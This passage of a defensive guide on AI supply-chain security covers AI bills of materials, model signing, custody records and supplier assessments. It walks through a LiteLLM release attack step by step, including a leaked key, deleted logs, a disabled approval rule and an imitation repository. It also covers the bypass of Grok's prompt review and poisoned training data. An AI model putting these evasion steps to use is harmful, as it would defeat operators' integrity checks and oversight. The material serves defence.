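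A format has fields for information but does not determine which ones a supplier should fill in. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of about 50 minimum elements in seven groups, which cover the document, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators. The elements for a model include its hash, its training methods and its lineage, including any models used for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Those for a dataset include the methods used to collect, filter and label it, and to generate any synthetic part. The system group also covers data flows to outside services, which the retailer would need in order to show that some conversations leave its servers. The working group considered adding a separate element for the system's degree of autonomy, because autonomy affects how much damage a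 compromise could do, but decided against it.

The G7 list is voluntary and is meant to supplement an ordinary SBOM. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a voluntary list does little to set a minimum. They also think elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs, and he and Leiserson want to repeat that process, in which a working group of suppliers, buyers and researchers first agrees on a short list.

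Their starting list has 21 fields for models and datasets. Most are basic, such as name, version, supplier, licence and a hash or equivalent. They regard four dataset fields as important but hard to standardise: original sources, parent datasets, country of origin and processing history. An investigator would want most of these after a poisoning attack, because a dataset's name and hash identify the file but do not show, for example, that a fifth of it came from one website.

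### What happened when researchers tried it

Nathanson and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, developed their list through three pilots. In the first, they designed a comprehensive AI bill of materials with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. Filling it in by hand took too much work to repeat at scale, and many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could check.

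In the second pilot, the team applied the design to the laboratory's internal AI platform and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta had not published. The team concluded that a form should accept "undisclosed by publisher" as an answer, and that developers and deployers need different questions. They also found that a list of ingredients does not show how they combine to create a vulnerability.

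For the third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), the team replaced most of the questionnaire with automated checks. AIRS has 41 fields, eight of them mandatory: the model's name, identifier, version, licence and file hashes, and three fields on loading files safely. The team tested it on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. AIRS blocked a file in a format that can carry executable code and rejected a weights file in which the team had changed a single byte.

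The check for contaminated or poisoned data did much worse. It scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, against 0.51 in a control run. At a setting meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught half of the cases, but the figure in the control run was 27%, where guesswork would give about 5%. With a sample of 30, such numbers are mostly noise, and Nathanson and colleagues use these checks only to decide what to examine further.

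AIRS concentrates on what a machine can verify from the model's files, so it leaves out nearly all information about training data. Its only field about the data's content or origin is an optional cutoff date, and it recommends naming the base model but doesn't require it. An operator that used AIRS alone could prove that it had the right file and still know very little about where the model came from. A better design would keep the unverifiable fields and mark each one as the supplier's statement.

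Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) automated the record-keeping instead in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*. They worked on secure research environments, where approved researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. Their software extends CycloneDX 1.5 and records the model and its dependencies before, during and after each run. It stores hashes of the model, container and results, along with a reference to the training dataset.

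The team used these records to rebuild software environments at four sites and reported 98.7% reproducibility. The remaining differences came from operating-system libraries that the software fetched during the run and that the original list had missed. Across 17 workflows with 6,520 components, the system matched components to 181 known vulnerabilities. Of its matches, 96.2% were correct, and it found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. Analysts' average time per check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

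The time saved is the most useful result for a Tier 1 operator, because it makes frequent updates practical. The 91.4% figure matters more after an incident. About one vulnerability in twelve was missing from the results, mostly because of undeclared dependencies and ambiguous version numbers, so an empty search result is good evidence, but not proof, that there is no vulnerability. Radanliev and colleagues tested the system under controlled conditions, and the main workflow predicted cancer outcomes with a conventional statistical model. The results therefore provide little evidence about large language models, and none about finding poisoned data.

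### A product with an undisclosed base model

Even a well-kept register can be wrong if a supplier leaves something out. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model. The launch post did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer found an identifier referring to Kimi in a response from Cursor's API and posted it online, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor then confirmed the base model, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported.

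Moonshot said that Cursor's use of the model was authorised through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI. So Cursor had failed to disclose the model's origin, but had not stolen it. A Cursor co-founder acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about provenance in future.

A register should never have blank fields. If a customer had entered Composer 2 in its register on launch day and left the base model blank, or assumed that Cursor had trained the model from scratch, a later search for "Kimi" would have returned nothing. Nobody has reported a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, but if somebody had, the customer would have concluded that it was safe. With "undisclosed" in that field, the search could have returned Composer 2 as a possible match, and the customer would have asked Cursor. Under CISA's guidance, whoever writes a list should also distinguish information they don't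 know from information they are withholding.

A base model belongs in the register however much training follows. Cursor trained Composer 2 from the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor, as eWeek reported, its own training took roughly three quarters of the computing power spent on Composer 2, and Kimi K2.5 accounted for the rest. It may be fair to credit Composer 2's performance mostly to Cursor, but the proportion of compute doesn't show how much of a hidden weakness in Moonshot's weights would remain, because Cursor's training might not have overwritten it.

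Friedman and Leiserson's list suits this case because it separately records a model's supplier, original producer and lineage. A customer would enter Cursor as the supplier and Kimi K2.5 under lineage, with a link to Moonshot's own entry. If the contract had included such a list, the omission might also have had legal consequences, since a mismatch between a product and its bill of materials can itself be a breach, as they point out.

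A customer that cannot get the name of a base model can ask the supplier to confirm that the model does not descend from anything on a given list, or to promise to notify customers within a day if a warning affects its base. If the supplier refuses both, the customer has a black-box component. Disclosure can also improve without becoming complete. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, openly starts from Kimi K2.5 and follows a published training recipe, but its additional training data remains undisclosed, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

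### Stale lists, silent suppliers and attackers

CISA recommends generating a new component list with every software build, so that the list is never older than the release it describes. This answers critics who say that component lists go out of date almost at once, except for parts that change between builds, such as the retailer's larger hosted model. CISA accepts that cloud services may change so often that exchanging lists would overwhelm both sides, and suggests that suppliers offer current snapshots through an API.

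Friedman and Leiserson concede that an AI agent may pick its tools while it runs and disappear when the task ends, so no bill of materials can describe the system's state at a given moment. Despite this limit, the operator can register the tools an agent is allowed to use and check logs to see which ones it used.

Trent (2026) argues in *SBOMs Under Pressure* that AI coding assistants routinely add code and dependencies that never appear in an ordinary SBOM. CISA advises recording copied code as if it were a separate local component, but a developer who accepts an assistant's suggestion may not know that it reproduces somebody else's library.

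The objection that suppliers will not fill in the lists is harder to answer. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest model companies treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and record each gap as a "known unknown", hoping that visible gaps and pressure from buyers will change what suppliers consider normal to disclose.

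The memo proposes creating that pressure in two stages. Buyers would first require suppliers only to keep an internal inventory and answer questions from it. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of software components, and a 2023 US law has government contractors certify that they don't use certain components from three Chinese companies. Meanwhile, the working group would settle the minimum fields, which the memo's model legislation gives it 540 days to do. In the second stage, government contracts would have to require a full AI bill of materials within another 180 days.

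The memo admits that the buyer has to take the supplier's word that an internal inventory exists and is any good. The plan also relies on buyers having bargaining power. A government can refuse to sign, but the retailer probably cannot make a leading model company reveal its training data. The retailer may benefit later if the government succeeds, since a supplier that has prepared a list for one customer can give it to others with little extra work.

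A detailed list could also help attackers, a risk Friedman and Leiserson do not discuss. An attacker who knows the exact version of a library can look up its known flaws. An AI bill of materials could also reveal which websites a developer collects training data from, and so where to plant poisoned text. But an operator can benefit from its list without publishing it. CISA's guidance allows suppliers to restrict access to authorised recipients and to withhold details, as long as they mark what they have withheld and let recipients ask about it. Attackers can often work out the components of widely used software anyway, so secrecy hinders defenders more than attackers. The register still needs protection, because a complete copy would save an intruder a lot of work.

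### What the EU requires, and from when

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a common machine-readable format. It must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components the product uses directly. Manufacturers do not have to publish the SBOM but must give it to market surveillance authorities on a reasoned request, according to the reference page *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*.

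This duty applies from 11 December 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents started on 11 September 2026. For the fifteen months in between, a manufacturer may have to report a vulnerability in its product but doesn't have to keep the list that would help it find the component responsible.

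The Act requires an SBOM to list only direct dependencies, while CISA recommends including transitive ones as well. In the reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, direct dependencies made up fewer than half of the packages. An SBOM limited to them could not rule out a compromised package among the transitive dependencies.

The SBOM duty may not cover models and datasets. The Act defines an SBOM as a record of components in a product's "software elements", as quoted in SafeDep's *SBOM and the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*. A library that loads a model is clearly covered, but it is doubtful whether the weights are, and a training dataset almost certainly is not. The AI Act partly fills this gap, since providers of high-risk systems will have to describe their training data and its provenance in technical documentation. That documentation need not be machine-readable, so a customer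 with 200 products could not search it the way it can search 200 SBOMs. A manufacturer setting up SBOM tools for 2027 can add its models and datasets in CycloneDX or SPDX at the same time, which would take far less work than reconstructing their history after an incident.

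## Custody records and integrity checks

A component register shows which files an operator uses and where they came from, but not whether anyone altered them before or after they arrived. A hash shows whether a copy matches the file the publisher released, and a digital signature shows who published it. To find out who could have changed the file before publication, the operator needs a custody record. The draft standard from AI + Quantum Ethics & Standards requires integrity checks in proportion to the tier, and custody records from Tier 2.

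### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. To check a download, the retailer computes the hash of its own copy and compares it with the published hash. An attacker would have to try roughly 2^256 files to find a malicious one with the same hash, which is infeasible. But if the published hash is on the same web page as the download, anyone who takes over the page can change both. The retailer should therefore compare new copies with a hash it recorded earlier or obtained some other way.

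With signatures, the retailer needs only the publisher's public key, however many files it downloads. RSA, a long-established signing method, also works with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The publisher raises 4 to the 7th power, divides the result, 16,384, by 33, and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. The retailer raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides the result, 4,096, by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches, and computing a new one requires the private key. An attacker could work out the private key here by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which no existing computer can split.

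Stealing the key is a more realistic attack, because a thief's signatures look exactly like the owner's. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign models without long-lived keys. When training finishes, the training software proves its identity to Sigstore, a signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the publisher stores the certificate and a proof of the log entry with the model. A customer can then check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

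Sigstore says its transparency log helps prevent a rogue insider from releasing a model under the company's signature. The log only makes signatures visible, so someone at the company still has to watch for any that nobody there authorized.

### Build attestations

A build attestation records how the publisher made a package, which a signature on the package does not show. Under SLSA, the attestation contains the hash of the finished package, the identity of the build service, and the inputs the service received, such as the address of the source code.

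The customer's software should first check that the signature belongs to a build service the customer trusts. It should then check that the hash in the statement matches the download and that the source address is the expected one. The source address is easy to neglect because passing the first two checks looks like success, but even an uncompromised build service will build malicious code if someone gives it the wrong address.

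SLSA's build levels measure how hard it would be to forge the provenance statement, not the quality of the source code. A separate SLSA track covers source code, and its highest level requires a second person to review every change.

### Signed models

A model usually consists of several files, so signing only the weights would leave the tokenizer and the prompt template unprotected. In the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, the signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes, and signs the list, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The customer's software checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares them with the list. If an attacker has swapped two words in the tokenizer, the check fails even though the weights are unchanged.

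The format did not yet cover how the model was trained. Maruseac and colleagues described embedding information about training data sources and hardware as future work, and *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, also leaves signed provenance attestations to later releases. In a GitHub issue, the developer ralphbean asked whether the model's signature should also include the hashes of its build attestation and bill of materials. Including them seems wise, because otherwise a distributor could remove an unfavorable document and still pass on a model with a valid signature.

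A customer should check a model's signature more than once. Google (2025) recommends checking when somebody uploads the model to a hub, when a team selects it for an application, and when a team uses it as the base for further training. The retailer should therefore check its base model's signature just before each round of fine-tuning, since the model may have spent months in storage that dozens of people can reach.

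Model hubs have adopted signing unevenly. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, using the OMS format. OpenSSF and Google's hub Kaggle built a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, so developers can keep their usual tools. Automatic signing would probably increase the number of signed models more than advice would, but these signatures mostly protect a model after upload. Someone with a stolen Kaggle account could upload a malicious model and have it signed.

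Publishers could sign individual changes to a model on Hugging Face long before OMS existed, but signing took extra effort and few did it. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face also did not show its users' public keys, so customers had to trust the website's own statement that a signature was valid. The 0.21% figure predates OMS, so it is weak evidence of how many publishers sign today.

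An operator can sign models itself without waiting for its suppliers to do so. The retailer, for example, can download an unsigned model, test it, and sign its copy with its own key. The signature won't reveal anything that happened before the download, but it will expose a change made later, as the file passes between the retailer's teams.

### A custody record for one change

Suppose the retailer has let its assistant approve purchases on credit, which moved the system to Tier 2, and now wants to replace version 14 of the model with version 15. At Tier 1, the retailer would only have to update the register. At Tier 2 it also needs a custody record, which might look like this, with invented entries:

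| | Entry for version 15 |
|---|---|
| People with write access | Osei and Duarte, engineers; Lindqvist, a cloud administrator who can grant herself access |
| Automated agents with write access | Training agent: test storage only, with a token that expires after an hour. Deployment service: live storage, but only for files with an approved hash |
| Change | Version 15 (88d1…e6) replaces version 14 (c04d…3a) after fine-tuning on the October 2026 set |
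| Who made it | Osei, through the training agent, 3 November, 14:10 |
| Approval | Duarte, 4 November, 9:20, for the file with hash 88d1…e6 |
| Verification | Base model matched its registered hash; version 15 passed the refund and credit tests; live file matched the approved hash at 9:41 |
| Exceptions to the usual rules | None |

Duarte approves a hash rather than a version number, so if Lindqvist, or somebody using Lindqvist's account, swaps the file after 9:20, the deployment service will reject it. Duarte also took no part in making the change. The draft calls this separation of duties, and it prevents a dishonest engineer, or a thief with one engineer's password, from releasing a model alone.

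The access rows list everyone who could have changed the file, which an ordinary change log does not. A log shows which account made a change, but a thief can use someone else's account or change the file by a route that bypasses the log. With the list, an investigator knows which accounts to examine and which credentials to revoke. The retailer should export the list from its actual access settings, because people working from memory will forget the administrators and the old tokens.

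Automated agents need their own accounts. If the training agent used Osei's token, the log would record the agent's actions as Osei's, and anyone who took over the agent would have all of Osei's permissions.

The custody record for a downloaded model has a large gap at the start. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* reports that on Hugging Face, any member of an organisation with write permission could alter any of the organisation's models. The retailer cannot find out who has that permission at the publisher of its base model. It can only record that it doesn't know, and begin its own custody record with the download.

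The closest control in NIST SP 800-53 is SR-4, which requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain the provenance of whichever systems, components and data it selects. Unlike the draft, NIST counts a component's location as part of its provenance, which matters for a chip that passes through several warehouses. But NIST says only that provenance "may" include the people and processes that modified a component, while the draft requires a record of everyone who could modify it. NIST also leaves SR-4 out of all three of its baselines, so an operator of a high-impact system can meet the high-impact baseline without it. The draft's version is more useful for addressing tampering with model weights, and an operator that already follows SR-4 could add the draft's record of who has access with little work.

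The custody record is itself a target, because an intruder who can edit it can remove the evidence. An append-only log makes editing detectable. Each new entry is stored with a hash computed from the entry and from the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters an old entry, its hash and every later hash change, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. Large public logs arrange the hashes as a tree, so a customer can confirm one entry among a billion with about 30 hashes.

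This does not protect the newest entries. If an intruder deletes them before anyone has copied the latest hash, the shortened log still looks consistent. The system must therefore send each entry immediately to a separate machine that the monitored accounts cannot reach. NIST requires separate storage of audit records for high-impact systems. The draft calls only for controls to be "effective and auditable", which is too vague, as the attack on LiteLLM shows.

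### The LiteLLM attack of October 2026

LiteLLM had tightened its release process only a few months earlier. After attackers published malicious versions in March, the company moved releases into a separate repository (a store for code and its history), stopped using long-lived publishing credentials and began signing its container images, as its chief executive, Dholakia, explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. It still planned to add SLSA build attestations. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) expected signing to protect users even if someone published a release with stolen registry credentials. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious release, so the attacker didn't need stolen registry credentials.

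According to the company's own analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the attack began on 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM mistakenly put a configuration file into a public repository. The file contained the master key to a platform on which the company ran AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, which kept working for 136 days. Overwriting a file does not protect a key that somebody has already copied. A simple login test with the exposed key before staff closed the incident would have shown that the platform still accepted it, and would have stopped the whole attack.

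On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the agent platform and found a token for GitHub, the website where LiteLLM keeps its code. A token is a string that a program uses instead of a password. The platform needed one so that its agents could propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's permissions, which gave the attacker control of every repository.

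A custody record that listed only people would probably have missed this route. A record that listed credentials would have shown that the agent platform, an experimental project, and anyone with its master key could change everything LiteLLM published. A token that could only propose changes in selected repositories would have given the attacker much less access.

That evening the attacker ran jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those runs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Copies of the records in separate storage would have survived. An alert for deleted run records might also have given LiteLLM eleven days' warning, but only if someone had investigated, since the activity came from a trusted account.

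On 21 October, the attacker tried to alter the release repository in the normal way, with a proposal and an approval, but failed because LiteLLM allowed very few accounts to approve changes there. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the restriction off. The two-person rule had worked, but it depended on a setting that one account could change. Changing an approval rule should require at least as much approval as the changes the rule covers, and it should trigger an alert that the owner's account cannot silence.

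The altered pipeline now took its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", an imitation of the real "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker still needed one more approval to publish a release. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the company's office, approves it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to allow more frequent releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

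Approvals from two accounts may not come from two people. The device would have been harder to imitate remotely, though Wang notes that the owner's token could also have removed the device rule. Wang believes the attacker preferred the engineers' tokens because they left less conspicuous log entries. Keeping the device rule would therefore have forced the attacker to take another conspicuous step, but might not have stopped the release. LiteLLM's custody record should at least have shown the exception, with a reason and an end date.

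The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. Within 15 minutes the attacker deleted the records of the release runs. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, and LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the release at 13:23, but the last container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. LiteLLM at first suspected that the tokens had leaked from another internal system's logs, and it took two days to trace them to the key from May.

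By then the release had reached many machines. Park (2026) points out in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* that the roughly 49,000 downloads include copies fetched by mirrors and automated caches, so the number of infected machines is unknown and probably lower. The malware collected passwords and keys whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. According to Martin, somebody was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models they could reach.

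Customers could not have prevented the break-in, but some of their own checks would have kept the release off their machines:

| Customer's check | Result for version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| Compare the download with the hash on the registry | Match |
| Verify the signature on the container image | Valid |
| Compare the package's contents with the official source code | Three unexplained extra files |
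| Install only versions and hashes approved earlier | The older, clean version stays in place |
| Wait several days before installing a new version | The malicious version is gone by then |

Comparing the package with the source code works because the attacker never changed the official source of version 1.107.0. A customer could have unpacked the package without running it and found files that did not belong there.

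A SLSA attestation might not have helped. The release repository was genuine, but it fetched code from the imitation. SLSA does not require an attestation to list every input that a build fetches, so this one might have named only the genuine repository. Even if it had listed the imitation's full address, the customer's software would have had to compare that address with the expected one character by character, because a person skimming it could easily overlook one hyphen.

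Cornelißen (2026) argues in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that pinning versions and waiting briefly before updating would have protected most customers. Malware can still be discovered while customers wait, because security companies can examine new packages without putting them into live systems. The researcher at Upwind reported this malware 27 minutes after publication. However, waiting also delays security fixes. When the attack happened, LiteLLM was already preparing to disclose an unrelated vulnerability on 27 October, together with a fix. A customer with a strict seven-day wait would have spent the following week running software with a publicly known flaw. Operators need a faster route for security fixes, and it is reasonable to require that the package be compared with its source first, so that an attacker can't avoid the wait by labelling a malicious release "urgent".

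### The change to Grok's system prompt

An attacker can change what an AI system does without touching its weights or software. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI announced the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but said that whoever made this one had got around it.

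The weights had not changed, so checking their hash would have found nothing. xAI would have detected the prompt change at once if it had compared the live prompt's hash with that of the last approved version. The draft's list of failures includes "remote configuration changes without change control", which describes the incident well.

To prevent people from bypassing prompt review, the program that serves the model should load a prompt only if its hash is on a list of approved versions, and nobody who writes prompts should be able to edit that list alone. Staff sometimes need to fix a prompt in the middle of the night, so an emergency route can let one person restore an earlier approved prompt but not write a new one.

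xAI promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, to set up round-the-clock monitoring, and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders read the prompts and comment on changes. It doesn't let them confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, since they cannot see the live system. Somebody who bypasses the review could also leave the public copy as it was.

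Custody controls do not catch a bad change that authorised staff approve. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI traced to an update in code that fed instructions to the bot. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI did not describe it as unauthorised. An accurate custody record would have helped staff find and reverse the update, but only testing could have stopped it before release.

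### Signatures and training data

A signature cannot show that training data was clean, because the signing program processes only the finished files. Google says that signing protects users if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Even then, poisoned data can defeat this protection, because the infrastructure may work as intended on data that somebody corrupted earlier.

If the labelling contractor signs the October dataset, the retailer can detect whether the file was swapped after signing, which the draft calls "unauthorized dataset substitution". The signature will still be valid if one of the contractor's employees invented some of the conversations. A custody record is more useful here, provided it covers individual rows. If the set has 12,000 conversations and the contractor recorded who labelled each one, the retailer can remove that employee's 300 conversations once the fraud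 is discovered and retrain on the other 11,700.

Reproducible builds let an outsider repeat the work instead of trusting a signed statement about it. For ordinary software, this can be very strong evidence. Anyone who had rebuilt LiteLLM 1.107.0 from the official source would have obtained a package without the malicious files. For trained weights, the same comparison is possible only if the model comes with its data and a repeatable training run, as OPEN-1B does, but few models do. A full replay can then rule out a hidden edit to the weights or an undeclared batch of data, but not poison in the declared data.

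Replaying only part of the run gives much less assurance than one might expect. Suppose a training run has N = 1,000 segments between saved copies of the weights, and an attacker edited the weights during one of them. If auditors independently replay k segments chosen at random, the chance that somebody catches the edit is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^k.

With 50 replays this is about 5%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 replays, three times the work of the original training. Auditors who divide the segments among themselves need only 1,000 replays for complete coverage, but they have to trust one another's results.

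Few operators will audit a base model this way, but fine-tuning is small enough to repeat. The retailer could fix the random seeds and the order of the arithmetic, run the same fine-tuning on two machines with separate administrators, and release the model only if the hashes match. An intruder would then have to make the same edit on both machines. Each machine also needs its own copy of the training software, built from reviewed source, because two runs with the same compromised library would produce matching hashes.

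## Assessing suppliers

An operator's own custody records start when a component arrives. Before that the supplier controls it, and a remote service never leaves the supplier's control. A supplier assessment is a documented judgement of how far the operator can rely on that supplier. The draft standard from AI + Quantum Ethics & Standards asks four questions:

- How good is the supplier's security?
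- What incidents has it had, and how did it respond?
- Who can access or change the component?
- How much depends on it, and how far would a compromise spread?

It makes sense to assess access and dependence first, because the operator can mostly do so from its own records and the answers determine how much work the other two deserve. The retailer's labelling contractor is small, but one dishonest employee there can put a backdoor in the assistant. The company that runs the staff rota may be fifty times larger but has no access to the assistant. Ranking suppliers by annual spending would put these two in the wrong order.

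The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues ranks suppliers with a criticality-based inventory taken from NIST's supply chain guidance. For each direct supplier, the operator lists the products, the systems that use them, and a criticality level based on how important those systems are. An operator with a good component register already has nearly all of this information and only needs to sort it by supplier. Sorting can also show that one company supplies several entries, for example when the cloud host also sells access to the hosted model.

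### How the assessment deepens with the tier

At Tier 1, one page per important supplier is enough if it records the four answers, the evidence for them, the conclusion and the name of whoever reached it. NIST's equivalent control, SR-6, applies only to systems rated moderate-impact or higher and lets each organisation choose how often to repeat the review. It also covers foreign ownership and whether the supplier can assess its own suppliers.

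At Tier 2, the operator must renew the assessment periodically and after any incident or material change. The draft gives no interval and does not define a material change, so the operator should write down its own triggers. Sensible triggers would include a new owner, a replacement model, or a new subcontractor with access to customer data. Tier 2 contracts must also provide audit rights or independent assurance evidence. An audit right lets the operator inspect the supplier's records or systems, or send an auditor. Assurance evidence is usually a report from an auditor the supplier has already hired.

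The draft calls for the "strongest assurance" for Tier 3 but doesn't define it. The vendor of the infusion pump system should probably insist on both independent reports and a right to audit, and then conduct audits. Thiergart and colleagues go further and propose continuously assessing every supplier against the same criteria, and checking again before each purchase or update. They would also have operators test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that each chip prevents the host computer from accessing its memory and rejects unsigned code. Few buyers could do this, and even those that can have to request these features years ahead, while the chip is still being designed.

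### What each kind of evidence can reveal

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Whether the supplier has considered a risk at all | Whatever the supplier doesn't know or won't admit |
| Certificate | That an outside body found a management system in place | Whether a particular safeguard worked on a particular day |
| Independent audit report | How a sample of controls worked over some months | Later events, and systems outside the audit's scope |
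| Technical test | A flaw in the product itself | Flaws nobody tested for, and careless staff |
| Continuous monitoring | Changes between assessments, such as a newly exposed server | Internal weaknesses with no outward sign |

Certificates are the easiest kind of supplier evidence to read too much into. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. One of its controls calls for a process to ensure that what the organisation buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. An auditor who issues the certificate has examined that process and others like it but has not certified any model, so a company could hold a valid certificate while distributing poisoned weights.

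In a SOC 2 report, common among American software companies, an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls, either as designed on one date (Type 1) or as they operated over several months (Type 2). The customer should check which systems and months the report covers and what exceptions the auditor noted. Many reports leave out the controls of the supplier's own subcontractors, so a report on a hosted model may not cover the cloud provider that runs it.

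The AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue from an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, gives customers and suppliers different instructions for the same control. Under its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), suppliers commission an independent assessment at least once a year. Customers read the assessment for gaps that matter to their own use, ask for evidence on AI-specific matters such as data handling, and raise concerns. They should then track whether the supplier fixes critical findings and check that the fixes address their own risk. This last check is easy to skip because the purchase has usually gone through by then.

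### The allegations against Delve

All of this assumes that somebody did the audit. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that automates compliance work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that the company produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply approved them. Delve denied this and, according to TechInformed, said that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports and that customers may bring their own auditor. Four days later, it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests.

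*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had accepted Delve, then quietly dropped it. That business decision proves nothing about the reports, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

One of the companies drawn into the affair was LiteLLM, whose website advertised certification for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, a general information security standard. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the certification work. Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would redo both certifications with Vanta, another compliance company, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since obtained a new SOC 2 report, according to its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

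The disputed certificates and the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 are poor evidence for each other. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner in its build process, and a company with a flawless audit could have been running the same scanner.

A customer can guard against a worthless audit report without settling what happened at Delve. It can look up the auditor's licence, write to the auditor to confirm the report, and ask who chose the auditor and who drafted the conclusions. The company that gathers the evidence should not also judge it. The customer can also check which dates the report covers. If a report on LiteLLM covers the summer of 2026, when an exposed master key still worked, the customer could fairly ask whether the auditor's sample included closed incidents.

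### Whether assessments predict breaches

There is little good evidence on whether questionnaires or certificates predict breaches, but there is better evidence for measurements taken from outside an organisation. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, collected 258 features of organisations' networks that anyone can observe without the organisations' cooperation, such as misconfigured servers and spam sent from their addresses. They trained a classifier on these features and tested it against more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. It identified 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that had not.

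The classifier would be less useful to a purchasing department than those figures suggest. Suppose an operator has 1,000 suppliers and 20 of them (2%) will have a serious breach this year. The classifier would flag 18 of those 20, plus 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 flagged suppliers, about 16%, would have a breach. Dropping all 116 would be absurd, but reviewing them first would be sensible, because a flagged supplier's risk is about eight times the average and an unflagged supplier's is about a tenth of the average.

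The data are more than a decade old and cover only publicly disclosed incidents. Suppliers that know which features a scoring service measures can also fix only those. More importantly for supply chains, the method relies on signs of a badly run network, and a well-run company that installs a malicious update from a trusted project won't show them in time to prevent harm.

### Mercor and its suppliers' suppliers

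Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). On 24 March 2026 two malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, and Mercor was one of the companies affected.

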